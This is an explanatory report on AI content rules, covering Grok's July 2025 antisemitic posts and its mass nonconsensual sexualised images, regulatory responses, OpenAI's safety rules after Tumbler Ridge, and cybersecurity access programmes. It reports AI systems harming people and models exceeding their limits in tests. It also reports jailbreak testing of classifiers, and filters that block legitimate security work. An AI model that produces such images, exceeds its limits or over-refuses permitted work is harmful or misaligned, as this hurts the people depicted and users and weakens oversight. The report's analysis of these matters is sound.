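On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Adolf Hitler, repeated antisemitic tropes and generalised about people with Jewish surnames, as The Hill reported in *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*. xAI paused Grok's public replies that evening and began deleting the posts.

xAI later apologised and blamed a software update, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company had changed code "upstream" of the Grok account, separate from the language model. The change accidentally restored retired instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. In one of them, xAI told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. xAI said the update also made Grok susceptible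 to users' posts, including extremist ones.

This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, because xAI had also loosened Grok's instructions on purpose. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI added a line to Grok's published instructions telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The antisemitic posts came after both changes, so it's unclear from the timing whether the deliberate one contributed. Musk gave another reason, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

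xAI removed the retired code, rebuilt the system around it and published the new instructions. It also said it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). That is an ordinary content restriction, and a company that had sold Grok on its lack of them adopted it within a day or so.

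American law did not require the ban. The US government generally can't punish people for praising Hitler or insulting Jews unless they also make threats or incite violence. Other countries set different limits on speech. Turkey banned Grok for insulting its president, a kind of offensive speech that many democracies would protect.

### The images of early 2026

In late December 2025, users began asking Grok's account to alter photographs of women and children by removing their clothes, putting them in bikinis or posing them sexually, and Grok posted the results publicly. Demand surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, counted more than 4.4 million images from that day to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous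 nine days.

To estimate how many were sexual, Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models. One picked out images of women, and the other classified these as sexual or not. The reporters then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were probably sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that studies online abuse, used a wider definition. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January and counted any that showed a man, woman or child in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. It found 12,995 such images, about 65% of the sample. Applying that share to a total of 4.6 million images, the Center estimated that there were three million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions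 of sexualized images*. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which the Center scaled up to about 23,000.

The second figure is much less certain than the first. Because it is based on only 101 cases, the true total could be between roughly 19,000 and 28,000, even if the Center classified every image correctly. The Center also counted images that appear to show children, a broader category than illegal child sexual abuse material.

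Neither estimate shows how many people were undressed without consent. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the Center did not look at users' prompts, so its total includes both altered photographs and pictures of invented people. A doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin did look at prompts, in a smaller sample of about 500 posts. Nearly three-quarters were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added, according to The Guardian's *Hundreds of nonconsensual AI images being created by Grok on X*. The sample is too small to correct the larger totals, but its results make it unlikely that most of the images were harmless fiction.

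X tightened its rules in stages. At the start of January it warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 8 January it limited image creation on X to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images, but those users could still make the same kinds of abusive images. About a week later it said it would no longer let anyone ask Grok's account for "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis".

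Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new rule also did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

xAI had updated its framework on 30 December, the day before Musk posted his picture. In it the company described Grok's presence on X as an aid to safety, because staff could watch public conversations and respond rapidly. The first restriction on image creation came after eight days and several million images. Nor did xAI add the subject when it revised the framework in June. The four main risks in that version are weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

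### When the picture is the offence

The usual distinction between restricting content and preventing unlawful acts does not hold for fake nudes of real women. Making or sharing such an image is a crime in many places, and the developer can prevent that crime only by restricting content. The image harms the woman as soon as the system makes it, and the harm grows when people share it. Instructions for a nerve agent, by contrast, do harm only if somebody follows them, which takes materials, skill and time.

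This also changes how reliable a filter has to be. If a weapons project needs 20 answers, a filter that blocks 19 out of 20 requests can still stop it. But if users made a million requests to undress real people and a filter let through one in 20, the rate xAI once accepted for biology, they would get 50,000 finished fakes, each of which would harm a real person.

Uplift also applies differently here. Other programs could already undress people in photographs, so Grok gave a determined abuser little that was new, but it made the abuse free, easy and public. Conger and colleagues compare Grok with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material, which hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023.

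Some of the images in the counts were lawful. Ofcom, the British regulator, said only that images of undressed people "may amount to intimate image abuse or pornography" and that sexualised images of children may amount to child sexual abuse material. Whether an image of an adult is unlawful usually depends on consent, which a filter can't detect. X's rule against revealing clothing is a substitute for checking consent. It would block Musk's picture of himself, though he obviously consented to it, and it allowed an image of a woman in a leotard made without her consent.

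### How far free expression goes

The best argument for loose speech rules holds even for people who dislike what Grok wrote. Somebody has to decide what counts as offensive, and in a chatbot that person works for a private company, which then applies its taste to millions of conversations. The resulting filter hinders people with unpopular opinions and those who work with ugly material, such as a historian of Nazi propaganda. An adult who asks for a tasteless joke and gets one has hurt nobody, and anyone who dislikes an answer can stop reading or argue back. Rules against offence also tend to protect the powerful, as the Turkish ban suggests. A developer could reasonably conclude that it should refuse only what the law prohibits. Mistrust of developers' taste also motivated the US government's 2025 order against "woke AI".

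This is a good argument for letting Grok say offensive things to an adult who asks for them in private. It is weaker for the July 2025 posts, because Grok published them to everyone from an official account. xAI exercised a publisher's freedom not to print praise of Hitler, which is part of freedom of expression.

The free-expression argument hardly applies to photographs that Grok altered to undress people. It relies on the people affected being listeners, who can look away or reply, but the woman in the picture is its subject. One woman wrote under a sexualised image of herself, "I didn't give you my permission". No reply could undo what Grok had made, and a child could not have given permission at all. Free expression does protect some similar images, including those of invented adults and political caricature. AI Forensics, a research group, reported that 6% of the images it studied showed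 public figures, about a third of them politicians. A ban on altering any picture of a real person would therefore also remove some satire.

Punishing users without restricting the tool works when offenders are few and the police can find them, but it fails when a service produces hundreds of thousands of images a day. A defender of loose rules could argue for this approach because the law treats cameras and photo-editing software this way, and X's warning to users rested on the same idea. Unlike a camera, though, the service publishes the images it makes. Punishing the user also leaves the image in circulation. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still on X, according to South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*.

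### The investigations

Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X under the Online Safety Act on 12 January 2026. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) lists the duties at issue, which include assessing risks before a major change to the service, keeping illegal intimate images from UK users and removing them quickly. X has to judge which images are illegal. Ofcom decides whether X's precautions were good enough, but it does not order platforms to delete particular posts. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases a court can have the site blocked.

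On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom's web page *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still lists the case as open. If Ofcom finds a breach, it must issue a provisional decision and hear X's response before making a final one.

The Act applies to services where users can encounter one another's content, to search services and to providers of pornography. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that many chatbots fall partly or wholly outside these groups. The Act clearly covers a fake that Grok posts on X, but it may not cover the same fake made privately in a chatbot's own app, although the victim has the same reason to object. Britain's data protection regulator and authorities abroad have opened parallel investigations.

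In January the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. The Commission is also investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. It had not reached a decision by 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026) argued in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that existing rules should have helped prevent the scandal. She calls the investigation a "critical stress test" of how the EU applies the Act, and asks what regulators can achieve against more disputed content if they can't enforce the law in a case of child sexual abuse material.

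### The European ban

Since 2 December 2026 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit or intimate images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that companies may not sell such systems or put them into service in the EU, and nobody may use them there. Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* reports that the EU acted after international outrage over Grok.

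The EU ban covers more than apps built to undress people. According to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, a developer may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against making such material. These safeguards could include safe prompt design or abuse detection. A general image generator therefore stays legal if its developer takes adequate precautions. The law now requires a content restriction that xAI had treated as optional, and it applies even before anyone has made an illegal picture.

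National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and victims can complain to them or go directly to court. Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover. On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep undressing apps off their services. A day later, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). One day is too soon to judge the ban, but many of these sites sell nothing else and have little reason to cooperate.

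How the ban affects companies such as xAI depends largely on what counts as "sexually explicit or intimate". A photograph altered to undress someone clearly counts, but one in which Grok has put a woman in a bikini or a leotard is a harder case. Images of the second kind were among the many that Grok produced in January. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

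## ChatGPT: adult content, violence and information about weapons

The EU ban still allows developers to let adults read erotic stories about invented characters. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would do so in ChatGPT, saying that adults should be free to choose what they read. A year later, it tightened ChatGPT's limits on violence and weapons, especially for teenagers, citing the danger to other people.

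### How OpenAI sorts content

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to the blogger Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version had separate rules for prohibited, restricted and sensitive content. The only prohibited content was sexual content involving minors, which ChatGPT was not allowed to produce, or to translate or edit for a user who already had it. Restricted content included sensitive personal data and *information hazards*, such as instructions for making a weapon. ChatGPT was not allowed to supply these, but it could transform text that the user provided, for example by translating it. Sensitive content, such as erotica and gore, was allowed in suitable contexts, including medicine and history.

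The rule on sensitive content restricts content, while the rule on information hazards is meant to prevent misuse. A user who already has the instructions gains little from a tidier copy, but one who can't read the original gains a great deal from a translation, so the case for the translation exception is weaker. Sexual material involving children has no exception because each new version is itself abusive. In November 2026 OpenAI added to its measures against such material by releasing a detection tool and prompts that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help, according to its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*.

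OpenAI published the current Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new text similar in practice to the old one, with the "red line principles" unchanged.

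He did object to a change in how OpenAI explains its highest-ranking rules, which neither users nor outside developers can override. The explanation now puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on protecting private information and obeying the law. OpenAI announced its stricter rules on violence the next day, so the new wording evidently didn't reflect less concern about violence. The Model Spec also describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the update.

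### The plan to allow erotica

In May 2024, OpenAI was already exploring whether to allow sexual content in age-appropriate contexts, according to The Verge's *OpenAI’s Model Spec outlines some basic rules for AI*. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) committed the company to letting people explore and create "without arbitrary restrictions", with guardrails against "real harm". Written erotica for adults is a natural candidate to be allowed under that test because it involves no real person, unlike the photographs that Grok altered.

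Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X on 14 October 2025 that ChatGPT would begin allowing erotica for verified adults in December. He said OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for users' mental health and now had tools to deal with the most serious problems. He also cited a principle of treating adult users like adults. When people criticised the plan, he replied that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world".

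OpenAI missed the December date and moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the plan indefinitely. The limits on sexual content therefore loosened much less than Altman had promised.

Any such plan requires a way to tell adults from children. OpenAI uses *age prediction*, which estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as their behaviour. While still building the system, OpenAI (2025) said that ChatGPT would automatically give users identified as minors a more protected version, with less graphic content and less sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. The Polish technology site Tabletowo dates the system's introduction to January 2026. OpenAI has since strengthened it, so that it keeps checking new signals and can move a user into the teenage version later. Adults wrongly identified as minors can prove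 their age through Persona, an outside verification company.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that OpenAI's October 2026 announcement gave no figures for how many people its age prediction system misclassifies. As an invented example, suppose a service has 100 million users, 10 million of them under 18, and its age prediction is wrong about 5% of each group. It would treat 500,000 minors as adults and 4.5 million adults as minors. The adults would be annoyed but could show identification, while the minors would have no reason to report the mistake. If prediction alone unlocked erotica, all 500,000 of those minors would have access to it. Requiring identification from everyone would prevent most of this access, but adults would then have to reveal who they are to read something they may want to keep private.

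OpenAI also added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec in December 2025 (Curry, 2025, *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*). In August 2026 it began the worldwide release of ChatGPT for Teens, a version for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI argues in *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* that keeping teenagers away from AI until adulthood would leave them unprepared, just as staying off the internet until 18 would have left an earlier generation unprepared. It says nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, building skills or productivity. That is a good reason to offer teenagers the service, and it also means that restrictions on them affect a lot of schoolwork.

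### Judging the answer instead of the request

The user's age and the subject decide only some cases. For other risky questions, OpenAI previously used refusal training, which taught a model to judge whether a request looked malicious, then either answer in full or decline. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced *safe completions*, which train the model to consider how harmful its answer would be. OpenAI's paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes the method.

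In the first stage of training, the model learns from examples in which it reasons about OpenAI's written policies before it answers. In the second, it writes its own answers and receives a reward for each. Helpful answers raise the reward, and unsafe answers lower it in proportion to how severe the harm could be. The model can help directly, by answering the question, or indirectly, by suggesting a safer way to reach the user's goal.

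A homeowner choosing an alarm could ask ChatGPT how burglars get past the wireless sensors on doors and windows, and so could a burglar. A model with refusal training has to infer which of them is asking. If it infers that the user is a homeowner, it may explain everything, including what equipment to use and how, and a burglar can influence that inference by claiming to be a homeowner. If it infers that the user is a burglar, it declines, even when the user is really a homeowner.

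A model trained on safe completions can give both people the same answer. It might explain that intruders can interfere with some wireless sensors, that better ones raise an alarm when this happens, and that an installer can test the system. It would leave out the equipment and steps needed to interfere with the sensors. The homeowner would still learn nearly everything she needs to choose an alarm, and little of it would help the burglar.

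The invented scores in the table illustrate why training would favour this answer. In this example, the reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, each between 0 and 1.

| Question | Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door sensors | Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Door sensors | General explanation | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| Door sensors | Polite refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
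| Nerve agent production | Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Nerve agent production | General explanation of the process | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Nerve agent production | Refusal that offers safe information | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |

In the sensor example, the general explanation gets the highest reward. In the nerve agent example, refusing does, because even a partial explanation could contribute to a massacre. Under this method, whether the model refuses depends on the harm its answer could do.

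OpenAI's researchers compared the two methods in controlled experiments. They also compared GPT-5, which OpenAI trained on safe completions, with its earlier model o3, which it had trained to refuse. They report that safe completions made answers to dual-use questions safer and much more helpful, and that the remaining failures were less severe. Human and automated graders consistently preferred the answers produced by the newer method. The controlled experiments are better evidence than the comparison between GPT-5 and o3, because those models differ in many other ways and a more capable model may simply write better answers. The researchers work for the company that was selling GPT-5, so an independent replication would be useful.

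Some later research keeps the refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method in which a model still declines the same requests but explains why and offers constructive alternatives. This is more cautious when a model might misjudge how much a partial answer gives away. Neither method helps much when someone splits a harmful project into many harmless questions, or when the person is dangerous but the answers would not contribute to the harm.

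### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

A mass shooting in February 2026 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, left nine people dead, including the shooter. OpenAI had suspended the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 after finding content that presented "an indication of potential real-world violence", according to *OpenAI says it will change ChatGPT safety protocols* (2026). Staff considered alerting the authorities but decided against it because they concluded that the user had no credible plan to act. Altman later apologised publicly for not telling the police, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*.

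OpenAI noticed the user and enforced its usage policy, so several of its safeguards worked as designed. Even if ChatGPT had refused every dangerous question the shooter asked, nobody outside the company would have known about the risk. Closing the account stopped the person from using ChatGPT under that name but did not make them less dangerous, and OpenAI could no longer see what the account's owner did next. Preventing the attack would have required someone to recognise a pattern over time and tell people who could intervene.

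A report might not have saved anyone, since eight months passed and the police might have found no grounds to act, but OpenAI's decision removed the possibility. According to Gizmodo, the company's systems flag conversations in which someone seems to be planning to hurt others, and human reviewers can inform the police if they judge the threat to be imminent. Requiring an imminent threat protects people who only vent or fantasise, but it also excludes almost anyone whose attack is still months away.

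If OpenAI lowers its threshold for reporting users to the police, a wrongly reported user may get a police visit, which is more serious than losing a few minutes because ChatGPT wrongly refused a question. Mass shootings are so rare that most reports under a loose standard would concern harmless people, just as most requests that a weapons filter blocks are legitimate. Some users who need help will also stop talking about violent thoughts if they expect OpenAI to report them.

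After the shooting, OpenAI promised to change its safety procedures and how it communicates with the police. Its *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) says the company trains ChatGPT to distinguish threats from news, fiction, history and expressions of fear or anger. Harrison Dupré, in *Too Little, Too Late*, called the statement "balmy" and its commitments "unobjectionable". Her criticism is fair in that nobody disputes the aim, and the hard part is deciding which users to report.

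Recognising danger over time is also a technical problem because warning signs can be "spread across messages, or buried within otherwise ordinary conversations", according to OpenAI. The company has tested "safety summaries", which give ChatGPT context about possible risks when it answers sensitive messages. In internal tests, the summaries made no meaningful difference to users' preferences in everyday chats. The method so far covers self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI may extend it to biology and cybersecurity.

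### The rules of October 2026

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced new measures against violence, which it said would begin to take effect within weeks. Some depend on the subject of a question, others on the user's age or recent behaviour.

| Measure | Applies to | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Less detail about past mass attacks and attackers | Everyone | The subject of the question |
| No practical information on weapons and security systems that could help someone commit violence | Teenagers | The subject, even with no sign of violent intent |
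| More cautious answers on information that someone could misuse | Everyone | Warning signs in recent chats |
| ChatGPT ends the conversation | Everyone | Signs of fixation on violence or on seriously harming someone |
| OpenAI may pause the account | Everyone | Several conversations ended for that reason |

Under the first rule, ChatGPT will not reconstruct a past mass attack, including which weapons the attacker used and how the attacker got them. It will also avoid comparing in detail how much harm different attacks caused. The rule applies even when the details are available elsewhere online and, in OpenAI's words, "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking" (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). Users can still ask how an attack affected its victims and their community, and how to recognise warning signs.

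With safe completions, OpenAI had moved from judging who might be asking to judging the answer. The rule for teenagers partly reverses this by making the user's age matter again. An adult who asks about door sensors can get a practical answer, while a 16-year-old who asks the same question may get only generalities. Teenagers can still get help with preventing or calming violence, or with reaching a trusted adult. OpenAI already prohibited help with planning violence and limited help that could lead teenagers to a weapon, so the new rule mainly affects questions that look harmless.

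In the same announcement, OpenAI said it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Since July it has notified parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, and it is working on similar notices for paused accounts. These measures come closer to what was missing before Tumbler Ridge because they alert people who can act, but they depend on the alerts reaching those people.

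Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media for families, had cast doubt on those alerts three weeks earlier. Its Youth AI Safety Institute tested more than 4,000 prompts on ChatGPT accounts registered to users aged 13 to 17, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026). The institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk". Test conversations about suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating produced no alerts on newly created accounts linked to parents. OpenAI disputed the findings and said much of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active. Even if it did, parents would presumably not expect a delay after linking an account. The institute did not test alerts about violence, which might work better.

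### History, journalism and curiosity

The rule on past attacks will hinder some valuable work. A reporter writing about gun-storage laws may want to know how earlier school shooters obtained their weapons, or a historian to compare attacks by scale. Public inquiries investigate the same questions to help governments prevent future attacks. The rule applies whatever the reason for asking, so explaining her purpose would not help the reporter.

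OpenAI restricts comparisons because they "could amplify an attacker's notoriety". Someone fixated on mass killers may see a ranking of attacks as a target to beat and use a detailed reconstruction as a plan. This argument has some force even though the information is available elsewhere. The details are scattered across many news reports, and ChatGPT can assemble them in seconds and answer follow-up questions. But a determined attacker can gather the details without ChatGPT, so the added help is probably small. The rule looks more like a restriction on text that OpenAI considers harmful to circulate than a means of preventing attacks.

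The harm to legitimate users therefore matters, though it is probably modest for most of them. Professional historians and reporters can use archives and court records, and should not rely on a chatbot for such facts anyway. The rule does more harm to a student or citizen who has only ChatGPT and a search engine. The ban on explaining how attackers obtained weapons is the hardest part to defend, because the answer is often directly relevant to what the law should be. OpenAI could give verified researchers fuller answers, as developers do for some cybersecurity professionals, but the announced rule includes no such exception.

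The main objection to restricting weapons information for teenagers is that most who ask are curious. They may have seen a film, started a story or grown up in a family that hunts. Some practical information also makes people safer, such as how to check that a rifle is unloaded. Whether the rule blocks that question depends on how OpenAI interprets information that someone could misuse. But teenagers planning violence have good reason to hide it, so a rule triggered only by visible intent would miss the most careful ones. A parent or an instructor can also teach safe handling better than a chatbot can, and the restriction ends at 18. The case for limiting operational detail is therefore stronger for teenagers than for adults, provided that general explanations remain available.

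### Whom the rules protect

Tabletowo suggests that the new features also protect OpenAI from the accusation that ChatGPT told someone something dangerous, since ChatGPT can now end the conversation. There is some support for this reading. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) lists protecting the company "from legal and reputational harm" among OpenAI's aims. OpenAI also announced the rules after a wrongful-death lawsuit and Altman's apology over Tumbler Ridge.

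The same measure can protect both a company and the public, so the company's motive is weak evidence of whether the measure helps the public. Some measures help the public more than others. Ending a chat stops ChatGPT from saying anything worse, which helps OpenAI in court, but a person fixated on violence remains fixated and may move to a service that doesn't watch for it. The interruption may still prompt some people to seek help. A referral exposes OpenAI to complaints about privacy and false accusations, so it is harder to explain as self-protection, although after Tumbler Ridge a failure to report may be the greater legal risk.

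The public can't yet tell how well the referrals work. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI gave no breakdown by outcome or place, no figure for an earlier quarter, and no number of chats ended or accounts paused or banned. OpenAI also did not define the warning signs it looks for. Publishing totals and outcomes would not help dangerous users, though an exact list of warning signs could.

OpenAI plans to publish more information in early 2027, in a report covering the second half of 2026, and to update it every six months. Its announcement calls the report both a "Community Safety Report" and a "Community Safeguards Report". The company has promised anonymised examples and relevant data. To judge whether the threshold for reporting is right, readers would need to know how many referrals led the police to a real threat, how many were about people who posed no threat, and how often OpenAI reviewed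 a user and decided to tell nobody, as it did in June 2025.

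## Cybersecurity help: the same request from defenders and attackers

With safe completions, OpenAI can give a homeowner and a burglar the same general answer about door sensors, because the homeowner doesn't need the details that would help the burglar. People who protect computer systems often need the details that would help an attacker, because they may have to try exploiting a flaw themselves to find out whether it puts a server at risk.

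### One question, two users

Suppose the makers of a common web server program announce a serious flaw and publish a corrected version. The administrator of a small company's server asks an AI model whether the flaw affects it. The model compares the installed version with the announcement, looks at the settings and proposes a test. If the server is vulnerable, she can fix it that evening. A thief targeting the same company could send the same question, including the words "my server", and learn whether he can get in.

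A content restriction doesn't help here because nothing in the question or the answer is offensive. Judging the answer by the harm it could do doesn't distinguish the administrator from the thief either, because both need the same fact. The model's best answer is often to recommend the corrected version, which helps the administrator and not the thief. But a company with thousands of machines can't update them all at once, so its staff have to know which flaws an attacker could use. They find out by testing their own systems with an *exploit*, a program or method that takes advantage of a flaw. Some companies also hire *penetration testers*, who break into a system with the owner's permission and report how they did it.

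The main difference between a security tester and a thief is the system owner's permission, which doesn't show in a request.

The problem has grown more serious as models have improved at this work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reports a test in which models were given crashes from an old version of the Firefox browser and had to turn them into working exploits. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of its 250 attempts, compared with 8.8% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, though the test left out some of the browser's usual protections. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Mythos 5 took over a simulated company network from start to finish in six of ten attempts. Nobody was defending that network, and no model AISI had tested could fully take over a similar one with basic defences.

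### One model under two names

Anthropic released this model in two forms on 9 June 2026. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers in Project Glasswing, a programme that had begun in April with an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic says the two are the same underlying model. Fable has extra classifiers, and the Glasswing version of Mythos runs without the cybersecurity classifiers.

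The cyber classifiers work in two stages, like Anthropic's newer filters against chemical and biological weapons. When they flag a request in one of Anthropic's own apps, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable and the user gets a notice. When a request comes from a developer's own software, Anthropic blocks it by default and returns a reason, but developers can choose to have Opus 4.8 answer instead. A user whose harmless request is flagged by mistake therefore usually gets a somewhat worse answer instead of a refusal.

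Anthropic deliberately made the blocked category wide, including dual-use work, and acknowledged at launch that its safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal". It estimated that they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Penetration testers presumably run into these filters far more often than the average user, as biologists do with the weapons filter. In one test of exploit writing, the filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, on average 27 steps into the task.

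The filters can be broken, but it is hard to do. Participants in a bounty programme spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. AISI's testers needed only a few hours to find a jailbreak that worked for single questions about attacks, and made progress towards a universal one. Anthropic expected the filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, and planned to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public.

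To detect such attacks, Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable, Mythos and later models of similar strength for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It says it won't train models on this data and that it logs every time a person looks at it. A company with confidential code therefore gives up some privacy even if it never triggers a filter.

### How Anthropic checks defenders

In June, Anthropic advised people whose security work Fable blocked to use Opus 4.8 with an exemption granted through its Cyber Verification Program, a form of trusted access. The programme then had a single level. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email to one successful applicant in September, sets out the terms. Anthropic stopped blocking basic penetration testing, *red teaming* (imitating an attacker to test an organisation's defences) and searching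 for flaws in return for a reward. The exemption covered one account and only the uses the applicant had described. Anthropic continued to block work on ransomware, mass data theft and the systems criminals use to control hacked machines.

On 6 October Anthropic replaced the single level with three tiers and added newer versions of Mythos. A bug hunter who works alone can now apply to use Mythos 5.1, although only selected partners could use its predecessor in June. The table summarises the tiers as Anthropic's help-centre page *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) described them in December.

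| Tier | Who may apply | Work it allows | Main checks | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether a flaw is real | Identity, a description of the work, account security | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | The same, plus evidence of professional testing, background checks and control of devices | Two weeks, but currently slower |
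| Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | The same, plus authority to test such systems and a review with the US government | None |

An individual has to show a passport or similar document and may have to take a selfie. Someone applying on behalf of an organisation also gives its registration number. Persona, the company that checks ages for OpenAI, holds the images. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that Anthropic can look at the records when it needs to, such as for an appeal, but does not copy or store the images itself.

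Members must also let Anthropic retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse. An organisation already exempt from retention on Fable or Mythos can keep that exemption for work on its own systems. The account-security rules exist because an approved account would be worth stealing. From 15 December 2026, even Defense Access requires a phishing-resistant login method, and Anthropic no longer accepts long-lived access keys.

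Anthropic forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion, election interference, attacks that knock a service offline, mass destruction of data and physical damage. It also forbids any request with a stated malicious purpose. Approval does not relax the biology filters. A security firm needs separate approval to use its access for clients, and Anthropic does not yet approve products that let clients prompt the model themselves.

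Anthropic may turn down an organisation with good intentions because it also considers where the capability might end up. An October version of the same page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), lists possible reasons for refusal, including the risk that somebody could compel the organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

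### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak, which it split into two tiers in August 2026. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends Daybreak Blue as the starting point for most defenders. Daybreak Blue gives approved users general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, with safeguards adjusted for tasks such as finding flaws, analysing malware and checking that a fix works. Daybreak Red gives users models that OpenAI has trained for authorised vulnerability research and security testing, the first of which was GPT-5.6-Cyber.

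Blue removes the cyber filters around Sol, but Sol can still refuse some highly dual-use requests, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*. A developer can switch off a classifier for one customer, but not the refusals it has trained into the model. This is one reason to train another model for testing teams. Anthropic also warns its approved users to expect some refusals of permitted work.

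On 5 November OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber and offered it first to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers. The Vanguard USA, relaying reports by CyberScoop and TechCrunch, writes that OpenAI considers it better than its flagship GPT-6 Astra at most cyber tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse. Testing teams therefore get a more capable model than the public does, with fewer restrictions. OpenAI says the model found at least 81 unknown flaws in Firefox. Reports differ on its work on the Linux operating system's kernel. CyberScoop reported exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, while TechCrunch reported corrections for 948 potential issues. Much of the work of finding a flaw is the same for a defender who wants to correct it and an attacker who wants to exploit it.

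OpenAI added identity and account-security requirements for GPT-6 Cyber. The model also checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour. OpenAI has increased its monitoring for rule-breaking, partly because its earlier models had exceeded their limits during tests that summer. Guardrails still block work outside the approved scope. Customers can still opt out of having OpenAI train models on their Daybreak usage, but opting out does not guarantee that their code won't be monitored.

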